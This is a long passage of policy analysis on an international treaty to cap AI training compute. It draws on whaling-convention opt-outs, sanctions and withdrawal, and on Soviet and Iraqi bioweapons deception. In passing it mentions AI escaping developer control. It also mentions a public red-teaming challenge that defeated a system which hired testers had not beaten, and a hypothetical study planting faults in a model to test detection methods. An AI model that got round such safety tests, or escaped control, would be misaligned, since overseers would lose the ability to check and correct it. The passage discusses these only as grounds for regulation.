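There is a good case for exempting some medical research. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, slightly more than the cap in these drafts. A model trained only on proteins is unlikely to escape its developers' control, though it could help someone design a harmful protein. The council could reasonably exempt such models on the basis of their training data, which inspectors can check, provided that it also reviewed the biological risk.

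A military exemption would be much more dangerous. An intelligence agency could argue, as the CIA did about the Soviet biological bomb, that it must build a dangerous model to learn what a rival might build. Rivals would then have a reason to do the same. Defence ministries would also want to keep the details secret, so other states could not tell whether a training run served its stated purpose. The better precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention's paragraph on delivery equipment, which bans the equipment whatever its owner intends. Without an exemption, armed forces could still use existing models and train new ones below the cap.

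### A joint laboratory above the cap

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human abilities. Member states would jointly run one secure laboratory, the only one in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and would share the benefits. Miotti's treaty text from the same year doesn't mention MAGIC.

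Supporters of a consortium argue that a cap alone is only a temporary solution. If nobody may study models above the cap, governments may never learn how to build them safely, and pressure to abandon the treaty will grow. If the consortium ran the only laboratory allowed above the cap, it would have no competitor to beat, so it could stop whenever a test went badly. Inspectors would have one site to watch, and states that gave up their own projects would still get a share of the results.

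The objection is that the danger of losing control of a model doesn't depend on who trains it. If runs above the cap are safe, states will ask why they can't do them too, and if they're unsafe, assigning them to an international staff won't make them safe. Scher and colleagues reject a joint project on similar grounds, arguing that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

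This objection is strong but leaves out the number of runs. Suppose, purely for illustration, that every run above the cap has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If rival companies and states make 20 such runs, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

A consortium that made two runs would reduce this to about 2%. It might also lower the risk of each run by working more slowly. But if the chance per run were 50%, even one run would be unacceptable, and the consortium's supporters can't show which figure is closer to the true risk.

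If states do create a consortium, they should license its runs one at a time rather than give the institution a general exemption. American practice on biological weapons shows how an exemption for an institution can spread. A report on a meeting of British and American defence officials in 2000 stated that treaties including the Biological Weapons Convention did not apply to the US Justice and Energy Departments. It recommended that the Defense Department make arrangements with those two departments for promising technologies that it was itself "prohibited from pursuing". Officials had put this in writing even though it was legally wrong, and Leitenberg calls the idea that the convention binds only one department ludicrous.

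### The terms of a licence

The applicant should have no vote on its own licence. In the draft from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and no member has a veto. An exemption needs ten votes, so the ten elected members could grant one even if all five permanent members objected. The United States and China would need four allies to block an exemption. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, both countries hold vetoes, so each could demand approval for its own run in exchange for approving the other's. A technical panel should therefore review every request first, and the council should be able to approve only runs that the panel has endorsed, while keeping the right to refuse them.

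Approval has to come before training starts. At the speeds given earlier, 2,000 H100 chips could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in about 72 days, so an annual review would often come after the model had been trained. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies treats an application as approved if its agency doesn't reply within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. This spares ordinary researchers long delays. For runs above the cap, no reply should mean refusal, because otherwise a state could win approval by submitting more applications than the staff could read.

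Each licence also needs a maximum in FLOP that covers failed attempts and preliminary runs as well as the final run. The Biological Weapons Convention restricts quantities of biological agents but gives no figures, so the US Defense Department could say in 2002 that it "does not set quantitative thresholds" for the agents it holds. All licences together need a yearly limit, or a state could obtain ten modest licences for one large programme.

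An expiry date matters more for an AI licence than it did for a whaling permit, because the same amount of compute can train a more capable model each year. If training efficiency triples annually, a licence for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP left unused for two years would permit a model that would have needed 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP when the licence was issued. Unused compute allowances should therefore expire after perhaps six months, and renewal should require a new application that includes the results so far.

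The biodefence code of conduct suggests that the agency should publish the purpose, location, size and dates of every licensed run, along with the safety findings, but let only inspectors see the training methods. Publishing the methods would be a mistake, since a paper explaining how to train models more efficiently would weaken the cap for everyone. The draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies is more secretive. Its agency shares information about a declared run only if it finds a violation, so other states would have to trust its judgment about every exemption.

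The trained model is the equivalent of the meat from research whaling. An applicant that could sell the model, use it in weapons or train other models on its outputs would have a reason to ask for a larger run than the research needed. The licence should require the applicant to keep the model in a monitored facility, run only the tests in the plan and delete the model afterwards, unless the council agrees to preserve it for further study. The draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies requires states to give the agency copies on request. Those copies would help inspectors but give thieves a second place to steal the model from, so examining it on site would be safer.

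The source of funding affects both applicants and reviewers. An agency that relied on licence fees would lose income whenever it refused a request. The same draft avoids this by funding the agency through compulsory contributions, based on the scale the UN uses for its own budget, and inviting voluntary contributions for safety research. States could use such a fund to pay for licensed experiments. The people running it would have good reason to ask for the smallest run that could answer the question, while an applicant spending its own money might expect a useful model in return.

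### A worked application

Suppose a state asks for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to test a method for finding hidden faults in AI models. Its researchers will train a model, plant faults in it and count how many the method detects. According to an appendix to the plan, 10²³ FLOP would be enough, so the state is asking for 50 times what it needs. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train gpt-oss-120B, released in 2025. The request is therefore large enough to produce a commercially useful model.

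The work is clearly research, so the request passes the first part of the International Court of Justice's whaling test. The second part is whether the design is reasonable. The table applies the Court's seven features to the request, whose details are invented.

| Feature | What the application says | What would mend it |
|---|---|---|
| Need for the restricted method | Proposes a new model without considering existing ones | Show which tests existing models can't support |
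| Scale | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Reduce to 10²³ |
| How the applicant chose the size | Gives no calculation for the larger figure | Explain every assumption behind the figure |
| Planned against actual use | Doesn't say what happens if the run falls short | Meter the chips, and revise the plan if use departs from it |
| Time frame | "Ongoing" | Six months, with a review after each stage |
| Scientific output | Promises "insights into safety" | Commit to publishing detection rates, including failures |
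| Cooperation | Only the state's own laboratory takes part | Let an outside team repeat the tests |

Scale and the missing calculation are the decisive failures, and a statistician could confirm them quickly. Suppose the researchers want to distinguish a method that catches 90% of planted faults from one that catches 70%. Under the usual tolerances for chance error, which give the factor 7.84, each method needs about this many faults:

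7.84 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 59

The size of the model doesn't appear in this formula. A larger model would therefore not make the comparison more precise.

The state's best reply is that a method may work on small models and fail on large ones. Safety researchers have good reason to worry about this. But the state can look for evidence of it within the smaller budget by training three models with 10²², 3 × 10²² and 6 × 10²² FLOP, which add up to 10²³. If the method catches about 90% of the faults in each, the results give no reason for a larger run, although the method could still fail at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the detection rate falls steadily as the models grow, the state can apply again with that evidence and a calculation of the next size it needs to test.

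The panel should refuse the exemption and approve the three smaller runs under the ordinary monitoring rules. They would cost roughly $100,000 instead of $5 million, based on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate of about a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP. The state could respond by deleting the appendix and claiming that it needs the full amount, much as Japan replaced a rejected whaling plan with a better-argued one. Even then, the panel should require the small runs first, because the state would find it harder to rewrite their results than its plan.

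## Opt-outs, non-members and withdrawal

If a panel refuses a state an exemption, the state can still look for a lawful way to avoid being bound by the rule. Whaling countries have objected to rules, joined the convention with a reservation, left it or never signed it. Excluding subsistence hunts, whalers have killed more whales using these legal routes since the moratorium began than under research permits.

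### The ninety-day objection

Under Article V of the whaling convention, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (2019), a change to the Schedule takes effect 90 days after the IWC notifies its members. If any government objects in that time, the change is delayed another 90 days for everyone so that others can decide whether to object too. The rule then applies to all members except the objectors, who are exempt until they withdraw their objections. Objectors don't have to give reasons, and the other members can't overrule them.

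The second waiting period protects a government from having to obey a rule that its competitors have just opted out of. It also makes it easy for objections to spread.

Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium before the deadline, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention*. Peru withdrew its objection in July 1983, and Japan's ended in stages between May 1987 and April 1988. The moratorium still doesn't bind Norway or Russia.

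Norway killed 752 minke whales under its objection in 1986 and 1987, stopped commercial hunting for five years, and resumed in 1993. Its annual catch peaked at 736 in 2014 and was 581 in 2022. The Soviet Union killed 6,056 minke whales under its objection over two Antarctic seasons and then stopped. Russia inherited the objection and has never hunted commercially under it, but could lawfully start at any time.

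A government can also object to one rule and accept another. Footnotes in the International Whaling Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) show that Norway and four other governments objected to a ban on killing minke whales with non-explosive harpoons. Norway withdrew that objection in 1985 but kept its objection to the moratorium.

### Iceland's return and Japan's exit

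Iceland didn't object in 1982, so the moratorium applied to it. It left the International Whaling Commission (IWC) in June 1992. In 2001 it tried to rejoin with a reservation, a statement exempting a joining state from part of a treaty, in this case the moratorium. The IWC's *2001 Annual Meeting* (2001) records that members disagreed even about whether the commission had the power to decide. The majority turned Iceland away. Iceland and 11 other governments, including China and Russia, called this illegal, according to Scoop's *Members Question International IWC’s Future*.

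The IWC narrowly accepted Iceland as a member in October 2002, after Iceland softened its reservation. Iceland promised not to hunt commercially before 2006, and not to do so after that as long as talks on a new management scheme were making progress. But it reserved the right to hunt if the moratorium was not lifted within a reasonable time after those talks ended. It resumed commercial whaling in 2006.

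The Dutch Treaty Database's *International Convention for the regulation of whaling* lists 19 governments that objected to Iceland's reservation, but they disagreed about what their objections meant. Sweden considered Iceland a full party without the benefit of its reservation, while Italy, Mexico and New Zealand didn't accept it as a treaty partner at all. Iceland replied that under general treaty law the moratorium didn't apply between it and Sweden. Portugal pointed out that Iceland had been a member in 1982 and had let the 90 days for opting out pass. Iceland had then obtained the opt-out by leaving and rejoining.

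Japan left the IWC for good in June 2019. It had announced its decision in December 2018, three months after the IWC rejected its plan to allow some commercial hunting. Under Article XI, a member that gives notice by 1 January can leave on 30 June, and others then have a month to give notice for the same date. Since leaving, Japan has hunted only in its own waters. Its catch fell from 640 whales under the 2018 research permits to 307 in 2020, because as a non-member it could no longer use the research exemption to justify hunting in the Antarctic.

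### Whales killed under each arrangement

The International Whaling Commission publishes catches by nation and legal category. These are the totals from the 1985/86 Antarctic season to 2022, without subsistence hunting:

| Legal basis | Whales killed | By country |
|---|---|---|
| Objection | 27,702 | Norway 16,127; Soviet Union 6,056; Japan 5,519 |
| Special permit (research) | 18,557 | Japan 17,637; Iceland 562; Norway 289; South Korea 69 |
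| Outside the IWC | 1,136 | Japan, from July 2019 |
| Reservation | 1,454 | Iceland |

More than half of the 48,849 whales were killed under objections, although research whaling attracted most of the publicity and led to the only whaling case at the International Court of Justice. In the same tables, the IWC lists fewer than 200 catches as illegal. That figure excludes unreported catches and the roughly 3,900 whales that Japan killed in the Antarctic under permits the Court later found unlawful. Even so, most of the known killing since 1986 broke no rule that applied to the country doing it.

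### The Sierra

Some whaling ships sailed under the flags of states that had never joined the IWC. The best known was the *Sierra*, a catcher boat fitted out to freeze meat on board. From the late 1960s it hunted in the Atlantic, first under the name *Run*, and flew the Bahamian, Somali and Cypriot flags in turn. Neither Somalia nor Cyprus was a member, so the IWC's quotas, closed seasons and species protections did not apply to the ship under those flags. The crew kept the best cuts and threw the rest of the carcass overboard.

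The *Sierra* still depended on IWC members. Its captain was Norwegian, and its whale meat went mainly to Japan, where the price justified the voyage. The IWC asked its members to stop buying from non-members, and Japan banned such imports in 1979. That July the activist Paul Watson rammed the ship off Portugal, and in February 1980 saboteurs sank it in Lisbon harbour.

Closing the market was the more useful measure because an owner could replace a ship or a flag more easily than he could replace the only large group of customers. It also gave other whaling countries a reason to join the IWC. The United States added pressure in December 1978 by formally naming Chile, Peru and South Korea as states whose whaling undermined the IWC. South Korea joined that month, and Chile and Peru joined in 1979.

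### American sanctions

That step relied on the Pelly Amendment of 1971, a law originally aimed at Danish salmon fishing. If the Secretary of Commerce certifies that a country's nationals are weakening an international conservation programme, the President may ban imports of fish from that country. In 1992 Congress extended this power to any product. No president has imposed a Pelly import ban over whaling.

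In 1979 Congress passed the Packwood-Magnuson Amendment to make sanctions harder to avoid. Once the Secretary of Commerce certified a whaling country, the government had to cut that country's fishing allocation in American waters by at least half. The United States did this to the Soviet Union in 1985, and within months the Soviet government announced that it would stop commercial whaling in 1987.

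Japan had much more to lose, because its catch in American waters, largely off Alaska, was worth many times as much as its whaling. In November 1984 Japan agreed to withdraw its objection and end commercial whaling by 1988, and the United States agreed not to certify it in the meantime. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required the Secretary to certify Japan. The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four on 30 June 1986, and Japan gave notice withdrawing its objection the next day.

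Japan responded to the threat by doing what the United States had asked, but it then moved its Antarctic fleet to research permits and killed three times as many whales under them as it had under its objection. The United States certified Japan over this in 1988 and took away its remaining fishing rights, but little remained because American boats were by then catching most of the fish.

Later presidents had weaker tools and used them less. Bill Clinton declined to impose trade sanctions on Norway in 1993, and Barack Obama chose diplomatic measures against Iceland in 2011 and 2014. Sanctions had worked best when the United States controlled something valuable that the other country couldn't get elsewhere and the law made the penalty nearly automatic.

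### Whaling in 2026

The moratorium survived another challenge this autumn at the IWC meeting in Hobart, Australia, held from 27 September to 2 October. Antigua and Barbuda and four other states proposed a resolution on the "sustainable use" of whales that opened a path back to commercial hunting. Mongabay's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that Grenada, which had not sponsored the text, withdrew it on the last day. The resolution could not have lifted the moratorium in any case, because the ban stays in force unless a three-quarters majority votes to end it, the same majority needed to impose it.

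Iceland resumed whaling, and its hunters had killed 80 fin whales by 9 September, out of a quota of 150. The government will introduce a whaling bill in February 2027, but reports differ on what it will contain. The News International's *Iceland plans permanent Whaling ban, leaving only Norway and Japan* (2026) says the plan is a permanent ban. AsiaOne's *Iceland to consider whaling ban, potentially leaving Norway and Japan isolated* (2026), which cites the government's website, says ministers are weighing several options and paying particular attention to a permanent ban. Humane World for Animals, which campaigns for a ban, also calls it a bill "to consider" one in *Iceland’s government confirms bill to consider whaling ban will be introduced*. A ban therefore looks like the leading option, but the government hasn't settled on it.

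If parliament does pass a ban, Iceland could still keep its reservation. A later government would then only need to change national law to start hunting again.

### Whether opt-outs hold a treaty together

Many diplomats defend opt-outs by arguing that states would otherwise leave or never join. Few governments in 1946 would have let a three-quarters majority set their catch limits without a right to refuse. A country that objects to one rule still attends meetings, reports its catch and follows the other rules, and it may withdraw the objection later. These diplomats would therefore rather keep Norway in the treaty with an objection than have it leave and be free of every obligation.

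Events after 1982 fit the argument fairly well. Norway and Russia kept their objections and stayed. Iceland had none and left, then rejoined once it could have a reservation. Japan gave up its objection, lost a court case over the exemption it used instead, and eventually withdrew. But these are only four countries, and the right to object hadn't stopped Norway from leaving in 1959 in a dispute over shares of the Antarctic catch. The Dutch Treaty Database dates Norway's present membership from September 1960.

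IWC membership can also do little to constrain a country. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaign group, complains that the IWC has said almost nothing about Norwegian whaling since 2001, while it kept passing resolutions against Japan. According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, another campaign group, Norway stopped requiring electronic monitoring on its whaling boats in 2023. Norway's lawful objection seems to have spared it much of the criticism that Japan received, even though Japan caught fewer whales in some years.

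The whaling opt-out probably still did more good than harm. Norway kills a few hundred minke whales a year, which doesn't harm countries that have given up whaling or tempt them to start again. A compute cap is different because much of its value to each state comes from knowing that rivals are observing it too. If China could object to the cap and remain a respected member, the United States would have little reason to stay below it. One dangerous model could also harm people in every country.

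### Reservations and entry into force

A compute treaty should therefore expressly forbid reservations to the cap, the definitions and the inspection rules. The whaling convention doesn't mention reservations or say who judges them, which is how 19 governments came to disagree about Iceland's reservation. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 rules out reservations to its main articles, and nearly every country has joined it.

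Opt-outs are a harder problem when a limit falls over time. If members could object to each reduction within 90 days, the states with the largest data centres could keep the old limit. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, avoids this. A two-thirds vote of its members, including majorities of both rich and developing countries, can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the new limits bind every member. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which each state can choose whether to ratify. A compute treaty could likewise let a vote lower the cap for every member, but require each state's consent to a new kind of restriction, such as one on inference.

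States that can't opt out later will be more careful about joining, and nobody will want to accept the cap before its rivals do. The whaling convention dealt with this by taking effect only once the states that mattered had ratified it. It needed six ratifications, including those of the Netherlands, Norway, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, and these took less than two years. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and still isn't in force, because several of them, including the United States and China, haven't ratified it.

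The list for a compute cap should be short. The United States and China have to be on it, and probably the Netherlands, which makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs. Taiwan makes most of the best chips but can't join most treaties as a state. The whaling convention faced the same problem, and in 1980 China declared Taiwan's application to join "illegal and null and void". Drafters could avoid this by requiring members to buy chips only from factories that accept inspection, whatever the legal status of the territory those factories are in.

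### Chips and cloud access for non-members

Non-members would have the same advantage as the *Sierra*'s owners, and members could respond in the same way, by refusing to trade. A compute treaty could forbid members to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. The ban would also have to cover cloud services, because a developer that can't buy chips can rent them in another country. And it should apply to members' companies and citizens wherever they work. Otherwise a laboratory could move its staff to a non-member, as some promoters of human cloning said they had done with their clinics.

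Denying chips to a country would put more pressure on most countries than the threat of losing fish quotas put on Japan, because so few firms make them. Smuggling would weaken the ban, though smugglers would struggle to supply a frontier data centre. The leverage also fades, which is a bigger weakness. Japan lost interest in American fishing rights once it had few left to lose, and a country that learns to make its own advanced chips will care less about losing foreign ones. China is already working on making its own. Trade restrictions could keep smaller states from becoming havens for AI training, but they are unlikely to force China or the United States into a treaty.

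### Notice periods

The remaining way out is withdrawal. Suppose a country owns 100,000 H100s that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the strictest proposed cap, in:

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

If the notice period were shorter than a training run, a country could start training on the day it gave notice and finish as a non-member. With a longer period, the whole run would take place while the cap still applied and inspectors still had access. The other members would also have time to negotiate or prepare.

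The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a 12-month withdrawal period. Like many arms-control treaties, it lets a country withdraw only if that country decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that members should have to wait only four months before leaving. Finke worries that a state outside the treaty could obtain enough chips for a training run at the limit and start building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members that had to wait longer might fall behind. Finke assumes that members can't reliably prevent or predict such a build-up. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would omit the withdrawal clause, and general treaty law would then usually prevent a member from leaving without the others' consent.

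Twelve months is the better choice for a treaty that also denies chips to non-members, because without those chips an outsider would find it much harder to catch up in four months. In Finke's case, members could respond faster, without any of them having to leave, by agreeing to raise the cap together if inspectors or intelligence agencies confirmed that an outsider was close to catching up.

### Chips after withdrawal

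A country that leaves keeps its chips unless the treaty provides otherwise. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a departing state must spend the 12 months before it leaves helping the others certify that it will be unable to train or run dangerous AI afterwards. Taken literally, this means a state may leave the treaty only after giving up its ability to do what the treaty forbids. A small country that depends on imported chips might have to accept that, but the United States or China could refuse.

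Scher and colleagues also suggest placing important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize or destroy it if its owner withdrew from the agreement. This would be more dependable than a promise if the host were willing to confront a great power. But governments may well refuse to put some of their most valuable equipment beyond their control.

A more modest rule would attach conditions to each chip when it is sold. Importers would agree that the chips stay under inspection for as long as they work, and that the supplier can reclaim them if the importer leaves the agreement. Suppliers of nuclear equipment have used similar terms, but these can do little against a determined state. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, kept its reactor and tested a bomb three years later. For either of the two countries with the most chips, the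 main deterrent to leaving would be that the other could leave too.

### When the limits should end

States are less likely to withdraw if they can see how the restrictions might lawfully end. The whaling moratorium made this hard to see. The 1982 decision called for a comprehensive assessment by 1990 but didn't specify what result would reopen whaling. In 1994 the IWC accepted a scientific method for setting safe catch limits, but declined to use it until members also agreed on inspection rules, and those talks failed. Conservation countries could reasonably argue that whalers would cheat again without inspectors. The whaling countries concluded that no evidence would ever be enough, and Iceland's reservation and Japan's departure both followed from that.

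Finke surveyed major arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that specified what would have to be true for the whole treaty to end. A good condition, in Finke's view, should above all track whether the danger has really fallen. It should also leave states some control, be easy to verify and have worked before, in that order of importance. No candidate does well on all four:

- A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it says nothing about safety, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race.
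- A period without AI accidents is also easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident, and safe use of today's models says little about stronger ones.
- Progress in safety research comes closest to the real question, but experts don't agree on how much is enough.

One possible safety test is whether attackers can make a model produce harmful output. Finke describes a trial in which hired testers spent 3,000 hours without defeating a system on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. A council that relied on the first result would have relaxed the limits too soon.

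Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The limits would run for five years while a new organisation worked out conditions covering catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If members couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it end.

If training efficiency triples annually, a cap fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would after five years allow training that originally took 10²⁴ × 3⁵ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the yearly reduction would have to continue throughout. The treaty's expiry is also a risk, because a state that wanted to resume training could block every proposed condition and wait for the treaty to lapse.

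A safer treaty would keep Finke's organisation and its deadline but reverse the default. The organisation would have five years to publish its conditions for lifting the cap, and the cap would stay in force until members voted that those conditions had been met. To avoid repeating the IWC's mistake, the treaty should also require a vote within a few months whenever the organisation reported that the conditions had been met, and make any member voting no say which condition it thought was still unmet.

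## Secret programmes under an uninspected treaty: Soviet and Iraqi bioweapons

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention. Instead of withdrawing, which would have warned the other members, it stayed in and breached the convention by running the largest biological weapons programme in history. Western governments got their first inside account of the programme from a defector in 1989. Iraq signed the convention in 1972 but built biological weapons, then hid them from UN inspectors after losing the Gulf War of 1991. The inspectors had sweeping powers but still needed four years to get Iraq to admit to its programme.

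### Why the convention had no inspectors

When Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in the late 1960s, its diplomats doubted that anyone could reliably verify compliance, since a weapons laboratory needs little space and can pass for a vaccine laboratory. Britain's draft still allowed for some on-site checks. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States and the Soviet Union removed those checks when they negotiated the final wording in 1971.

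The Soviet government had long resisted letting foreign inspectors onto its territory, and the Americans had less reason than usual to insist on inspections. President Nixon had ended the American bioweapons programme in November 1969, and many of his officials thought such weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union would gain little by cheating. Without inspections, states could only complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

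That reasoning depended on biological weapons staying as unreliable as they were in 1969. In 1973, the year after the treaty opened for signature, American scientists showed they could move genes from one organism into another. A government that leaves inspections out of a compute cap because today's models seem manageable would likewise be assuming that future models will be no harder to manage.

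### Biopreparat and the military directorate

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. According to Leitenberg, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the government signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet biology then lagged far behind the West's. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, argues that leading scientists promised new weapons in order to bring genetic engineering into the country.

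Soviet leaders may also have believed that the Americans were cheating. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed on the claim that the United States was secretly continuing its weapons programme. Officials in Washington found out and stopped the deception in mid-1971. Leitenberg found no reference to it in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, so its effect on the Soviet decision remains unknown.

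The 15th Directorate of the Soviet General Staff ran the military laboratories. In the mid-1970s the government added Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian organisation for making medicines and vaccines. Its main secret task, code-named Ferment, was to develop weapons against people. A parallel programme called Ekology dealt with weapons against animals and crops. Institutes under the ministries of health and agriculture also took part.

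Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 Soviet research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, lists five military facilities and nearly 50 institutes under civilian cover, a similar total. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history of the programme, puts the workforce at 65,000, including support staff.

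The cover stories lasted partly because they were partly true. Biopreparat made medicines, the agriculture ministry's institutes studied livestock diseases, and the health ministry's anti-plague institutes fought plague. Visitors could see this civilian work, and employees who noticed other work were often told it was for defence. According to Zilinskas, even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to learn how the leadership made decisions about biological weapons.

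At least seven or eight of the factories were reserve plants that could start making weapons within a year if the government expected a major war. An inspector who visited one in peacetime might have found no weapons, and would then have had to show from its size, layout or paperwork that it was part of a weapons programme.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

The programme came closest to exposure in April 1979, when people began dying of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million east of Moscow. Reports reached the Western press in early 1980. Soviet journals reported that year that livestock south of the city had caught the disease and that people had fallen ill after eating or handling the meat. American intelligence agencies suspected a leak from Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the city.

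The meat story was plausible because anthrax had circulated among the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and sheep and cattle outside the city had died of it that spring. The authorities had put up posters warning against uninspected meat and burned meat seized from vehicles at checkpoints. In 1988 two Soviet doctors who had dealt with the outbreak came to the United States and presented 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 on the skin, with 64 deaths. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against biological weapons in the 1960s, attended the meetings with several colleagues. They found the doctors' account plausible but wanted more evidence.

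Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) could not collect their evidence until the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* describes their two visits to the city, in June 1992 and August 1993. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team pieced together a list of patients from other sources. The Russian government had drawn up a list of 68 dead to compensate their families. The researchers checked it against gravestones and pathologists' notes from 42 autopsies, and interviewed relatives and friends to find out where the victims had been before they fell ill.

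Investigators dated the exposure from the movements of army reservists. Nine patients had lived and worked outside the southern part of the city where most victims were. Five of the nine were reservists who had attended daytime classes at a military base next to Compound 19, beginning on Monday 2 April. If they caught anthrax there, they must have been exposed during the day that week.

The team then mapped where 66 patients had probably been during the day that week. It placed most workers at their workplaces, pensioners and night workers at home, and the reservists at the base. The map placed 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere.

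Weather records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along this line for most of Monday 2 April, but in fewer than 2% of the reports for the rest of the month. Six villages where animals had died of anthrax lay on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days after 2 April. Tainted meat could have made people ill in many parts of the city, but it does not readily explain why the victims were those who had been downwind of a laboratory that Monday. Russian pathologists had also found that the dead had inhaled the bacteria.

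Meselson and colleagues concluded that the anthrax had escaped from Compound 19 that day, but they couldn't say what its staff had been doing. Officials there said the staff had been developing a vaccine, which the convention allows. So even after 15 years, proof of the leak did not show that the Soviet Union had breached the convention.

### The defectors and the stalled visits

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, supplied much of the missing evidence when he defected to Britain in October 1989. In March 1990, the American and British governments asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen more occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when presidents, ministers or ambassadors raised the issue. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied the programme existed, although Politburo documents show he knew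 about it.

The Soviet government let American and British experts visit four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The hosts had prepared for the visit and kept some rooms and equipment off limits. The experts still saw test facilities and production capacity that made little sense for the declared civilian work, and they came away believing Pasechnik. But they got no admission from their hosts and no access to the military laboratories.

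One of the hosts was Biopreparat's first deputy chief, Kanatjan Alibekov, who emigrated to the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. In *Biohazard*, he says he gave American officials their "first comprehensive picture" of the organisation's work. He had spent 17 years there and was senior enough to describe how the institutes fitted together. He told PBS Frontline that the Sverdlovsk leak began when workers forgot to replace a filter in an exhaust system.

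Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until that March. In April he ordered an end to it. He had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak, and in May a newspaper quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted "our military developments were the cause". But the officials who had run the programme kept their jobs, and new defectors reported that work was continuing.

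Under American and British pressure, Russia signed a Trilateral Statement with the two countries that September, promising access to its biological sites. Western teams visited four non-military sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited American and British ones, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. The talks on military laboratories dragged on until 1996 without a single visit. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators for obstructing the talks until they failed and Yeltsin for losing interest.

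The United States and the European Union had more success with civilian sites. They paid to convert former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities, and the access they gained by doing so showed that these had moved to legitimate work. The military laboratories never opened to outsiders. In 2016 Zilinskas described them as still closed and noted that high-level Russian officials had gone back to calling the Soviet programme purely defensive.

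### Iraq's growth medium

Iraq faced far tougher scrutiny. After the Gulf War the Security Council set up a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy its banned weapons, and kept sanctions in place until that work was done. UNSCOM could inspect any site it chose, interview staff, install cameras and fly reconnaissance aircraft over the country.

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons, though by its own later account it had 157 filled bombs and 25 missile warheads. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999* (1999) lists the deceptions that followed. Officials rehearsed answers to the inspectors' likely questions and cleaned the equipment at Al Hakam, the main production plant. When inspectors came in September, the staff showed them a fake laboratory and said that the plant made animal feed. Iraq kept to this story for almost four years, while UNSCOM inspected the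 plant repeatedly.

Inspectors made more progress when they looked at Iraq's purchases. FAS's *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program* describes a review in autumn 1994 that tried to draw up a material balance, a set of accounts for a physical substance:

amount acquired = amount used + amount lost or destroyed + amount in stock + unexplained remainder

The most telling substance was growth medium, the nutrient on which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections. The figures come from the report that UNSCOM (1995) sent to the Security Council that April. Iraq's import agency had bought nearly 39,000 kg in 1988, supposedly for hospitals, which by Iraq's own account used less than 200 kg a year:

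39,000 ÷ 200 = 195 years' supply

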